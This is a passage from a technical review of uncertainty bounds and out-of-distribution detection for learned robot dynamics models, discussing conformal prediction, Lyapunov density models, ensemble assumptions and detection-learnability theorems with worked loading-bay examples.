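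$$P\big(e_{n+1}\le e_{(k)}\big)\ge\frac{k}{n+1},$$

where $e_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest held-out error. With 99 held-out stops, the 90th smallest error is a valid 90% bound for the next stop. This holds for any model, however bad, although a bad model gets a wide bound.

Scaling the bound by disagreement lets it vary from state to state. The engineer divides each held-out error by the disagreement $u$ at that point and finds the 90th smallest ratio. If it is 4, the bound for a new state and action is $4u(s,a)$. A ranking alone does not provide this multiplier. The coverage is 90% even if disagreement ranks errors badly, but if it ranks them well, the bound will also be narrow on easy stops and wide on hard ones.

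But the 90% is an average over held-out sets and new cases together, not a probability for a particular state. Conformal prediction allows the result in the earlier example, where overall coverage was about 90% although the intervals on wet floors held only 20% of the time. The two-environments argument applies to any state that never occurs under the calibration policy. For such a state, any finite bound fails in some environment that would have produced the same calibration data.

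Consecutive steps of a trip aren't exchangeable, because they depend on each other. The engineer can instead treat each trip as one case and score it by its largest ratio of error to disagreement. The 90th smallest score from 99 trips then gives a bound that holds at every step of a new trip with at least 90% probability. Each trip supplies only one score, so with nine recordings the highest coverage that can be guaranteed is 90%, and the bound is then the largest of the nine scores. Singh claims no conformal guarantee for the per-horizon rescaling described earlier.

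The guarantee no longer holds when the robot changes its behaviour, which is the purpose of planning. If the distribution of new cases differs from the calibration distribution by a total variation distance $T$, coverage can fall from 90% to $90\%-T$, which is 60% when $T=0.3$.

The planner's choice among plans creates a further problem. Suppose it compares 512 plans, each individually exchangeable with the held-out ones. For a bound to hold on all 512 with a probability of 90%, the engineer can allow each plan a failure probability of only 0.1/512, or about 0.02%. That requires at least 5,119 held-out plans that the robot has carried out. A planner that draws new candidates around its best ones violates even the exchangeability assumption, because it searches in places the held-out plans didn't cover.

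Changed dynamics also break exchangeability. In the loading bay, a 90% interval for a push on dry ground runs from about 0.84 to 1.16 m/s. On ice the average is 0.6 m/s, so if the noise stays the same, coverage falls to about 1%. The engineer can recalibrate on ice, but the robot has to collect the data by driving there without a valid bound.

### Staying where the data are dense

If a bound fails away from the data, the robot could stay near the data. A simple density threshold doesn't ensure this, because a familiar action can lead to a state where every next action is unfamiliar. Suppose the recordings contain many examples of the robot accelerating towards a corner, but the operator usually stopped recording before the corner. Accelerating has a density of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.05 allows it. The robot then can't slow down in time, and taking the corner at that speed has a density of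 only 0.01.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, replace the density at the current step with the lowest density the robot will have to accept later. For deterministic dynamics and a data density $P$, they define

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\ \max_{t\ge0}\ -\log P(s_t,a_t).$$

The maximum is the value at the least familiar moment on a route, and the minimum is that value when the robot chooses its later actions to make that moment as familiar as possible. In the example, $G$ for accelerating is at least $-\log0.01=4.6$, above the threshold of $-\log0.05=3.0$, so the controller rejects it. If $G(s_0,a_0)\le-\log c$, some sequence of actions keeps the density at $c$ or above forever. $G$ is like a Lyapunov function, with unfamiliarity in place of energy.

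Planning further ahead with an ordinary density threshold doesn't solve the problem. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct an example in which the planner has the exact dynamics and density but still ends up in a state where every action is almost absent from the data.

The guarantee can also be very restrictive. In a simulated system that spirals outwards unless corrected, random actions produced plenty of data, but the controller could stay in the densest part of it only within a small region. When a stabilising controller had collected the data, this was possible in most of the dense region. On the simulated hopper, a low threshold let the robot fall over, a high one made it stand still, and one in between let it hop to its target.

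In practice $G$ has to be learned, and so does $P$. Kang and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee that allows for both errors. It assumes that the estimated log-density is within $\epsilon_p$ of the true one at every state and action. If $\Delta$ stands for the errors in learning $G$ and the system settles after finitely many steps, the density the robot can maintain satisfies

$$\log P(s_t,a_t)\ge\log c-\frac{\Delta\,e^{\epsilon_p}}{c}-\epsilon_p .$$

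With $c=0.05$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\epsilon_p=0.5$, the guaranteed density falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. Because the bound divides by $c$, it is especially weak at low thresholds, and only low thresholds leave the robot some freedom.

The assumption about $\epsilon_p$ is also hard to justify. Where the data distribution has zero density, $\log P$ is minus infinity, so no finite estimate can be within $\epsilon_p$ of it. An appendix replaces the condition with one that holds only with high probability. Kang and colleagues estimate the density with a normalising flow, a type of model that Kirichenko and colleagues studied for its failures on images. A flow will probably do better on a robot's few state variables, but its errors would still matter most in unfamiliar regions, where there is no data to check them against.

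Even a perfect density model would only keep the robot near its training data, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee an accurate dynamics model.

### Assuming that the ensemble is unbiased

The proof for UPSi, the safety filter described earlier, assumes that the ensemble is unbiased wherever the filter uses the model. Frauenknecht and colleagues make a similar assumption wherever disagreement is low, which lets them treat the members' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution. Sensor fusion gives a standard way to combine such measurements:

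$$\bar\Sigma=\Big(\frac1M\sum_m\Sigma_m^{-1}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \bar\mu=\bar\Sigma\,\frac1M\sum_m\Sigma_m^{-1}\mu_m,$$

where $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the mean and covariance that member $m$ predicts. Members that predict less noise get more weight. If one member predicts 1.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another predicts 2.0 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined mean is 1.1 m/s.

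This is reasonable if the members' errors are independent. But whether the ensemble is unbiased depends on the environment as much as on the networks. An ensemble trained on the recordings the two hospitals share makes the same predictions for both ramps, so it can be unbiased in at most one of them, and low disagreement doesn't show which.

Recordings made elsewhere can't alone establish a narrow bound on the ramp, so any later theorem about ensembles will also need an assumption, though that assumption may be more plausible or easier to test.

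### Can a detector at least guarantee an alarm?

Even a detector that only has to flag unfamiliar data, without bounding the model's error, cannot be guaranteed to work without assumptions about what those data look like. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove this in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. For any score computed from a single observation, there is some unfamiliar distribution on which the score does no better than chance, even if the score is computed using the exact familiar distribution. The theorem requires that different observations can share a score, which is normal when a detector reduces many variables to one number.

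The proof relies on a change in the observations that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. In the loading bay, for example, suppose the alarm uses the size of the standardised residual, $|z|$. A new surface turns every push that would have been slower than 1.0 m/s into one that is faster than 1.0 m/s by the same amount. The robot is 0.08 m/s faster on average, but the distribution of $|z|$ is the same, so the alarm sounds exactly as often. Averaging the signed residual over a few dozen pushes would reveal the change. The theorem doesn't rule out this test, because it covers only single observations.

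Zhang and colleagues also show that no test is perfect if familiar and unfamiliar observations can be identical. In the loading bay, a threshold at 0.8 m/s, halfway between the averages on dry ground and on ice, misclassifies 2.3% of pushes on each surface. That is a good detector, so this second result matters much less in practice.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether more training data would eventually help. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error as the data grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Detection isn't learnable if all pairs are allowed, including overlapping ones. Even when overlap is ruled out, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only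 if the number of possible inputs is finite. A robot's positions and speeds are continuous, so they don't meet this condition.

Garov and Chaudhuri show that detection becomes learnable under a stronger restriction, namely that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones. Their procedure accepts an input only if no allowed unfamiliar distribution could have produced it, given the sample. With a gap of $\tau$, this is a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts any input within $\tau$ of a recorded point and flags the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rare as the data grow. If the familiar inputs also fit in a region of known size, one can say in advance how many samples are enough.

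When familiar and unfamiliar distributions don't overlap, it is also sufficient that the densities of either the familiar or the unfamiliar ones can't change too abruptly. These results make useful detection look more achievable than Fang and colleagues' theorems alone suggest. But tyres wear gradually, with no natural gap between slightly worn and badly worn, and an input can be unfamiliar without the model being wrong about it.

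Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate for reinforcement learning. They train several conditional autoencoders to reconstruct each next state given the current one, and set a threshold at the $\delta$-quantile of the reconstruction errors from the training environment. The detector raises an alarm if no autoencoder has an error below the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees that it catches a share $1-\delta$ of out-of-distribution transitions.

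The calibration uses only ordinary transitions, so it can't support that claim. With $\delta=0.05$, about 95% of ordinary errors lie above the threshold, so a detector with one autoencoder raises an alarm on about 95% of ordinary transitions. It would catch 95% of unfamiliar ones if their errors were at least as large as ordinary errors, but an alarm that sounded at random 95% of the time would catch just as many. The detector can miss a change in the dynamics almost every time if the change makes the next state easier to reconstruct, for instance by removing its random variation.

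Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use five autoencoders to reduce them. The detector flags a transition only when all five reconstruction errors exceed the threshold, and it flags between 75% and 95% of ordinary transitions. This rule also weakens the claimed guarantee, because all five errors must exceed the threshold for an unfamiliar transition too. Calibration on ordinary data can properly limit only the rate of false alarms, as in Seo and colleagues' safety filter, and even that requires exchangeable data, which consecutive transitions are not.

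Their experiments report only the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so they don't test the guaranteed rate. On four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes each, the detector's area averaged between 0.76 and 0.88 over unfamiliar states and changed dynamics, the highest of the five detectors on every task. On changed dynamics alone, it scored between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM.
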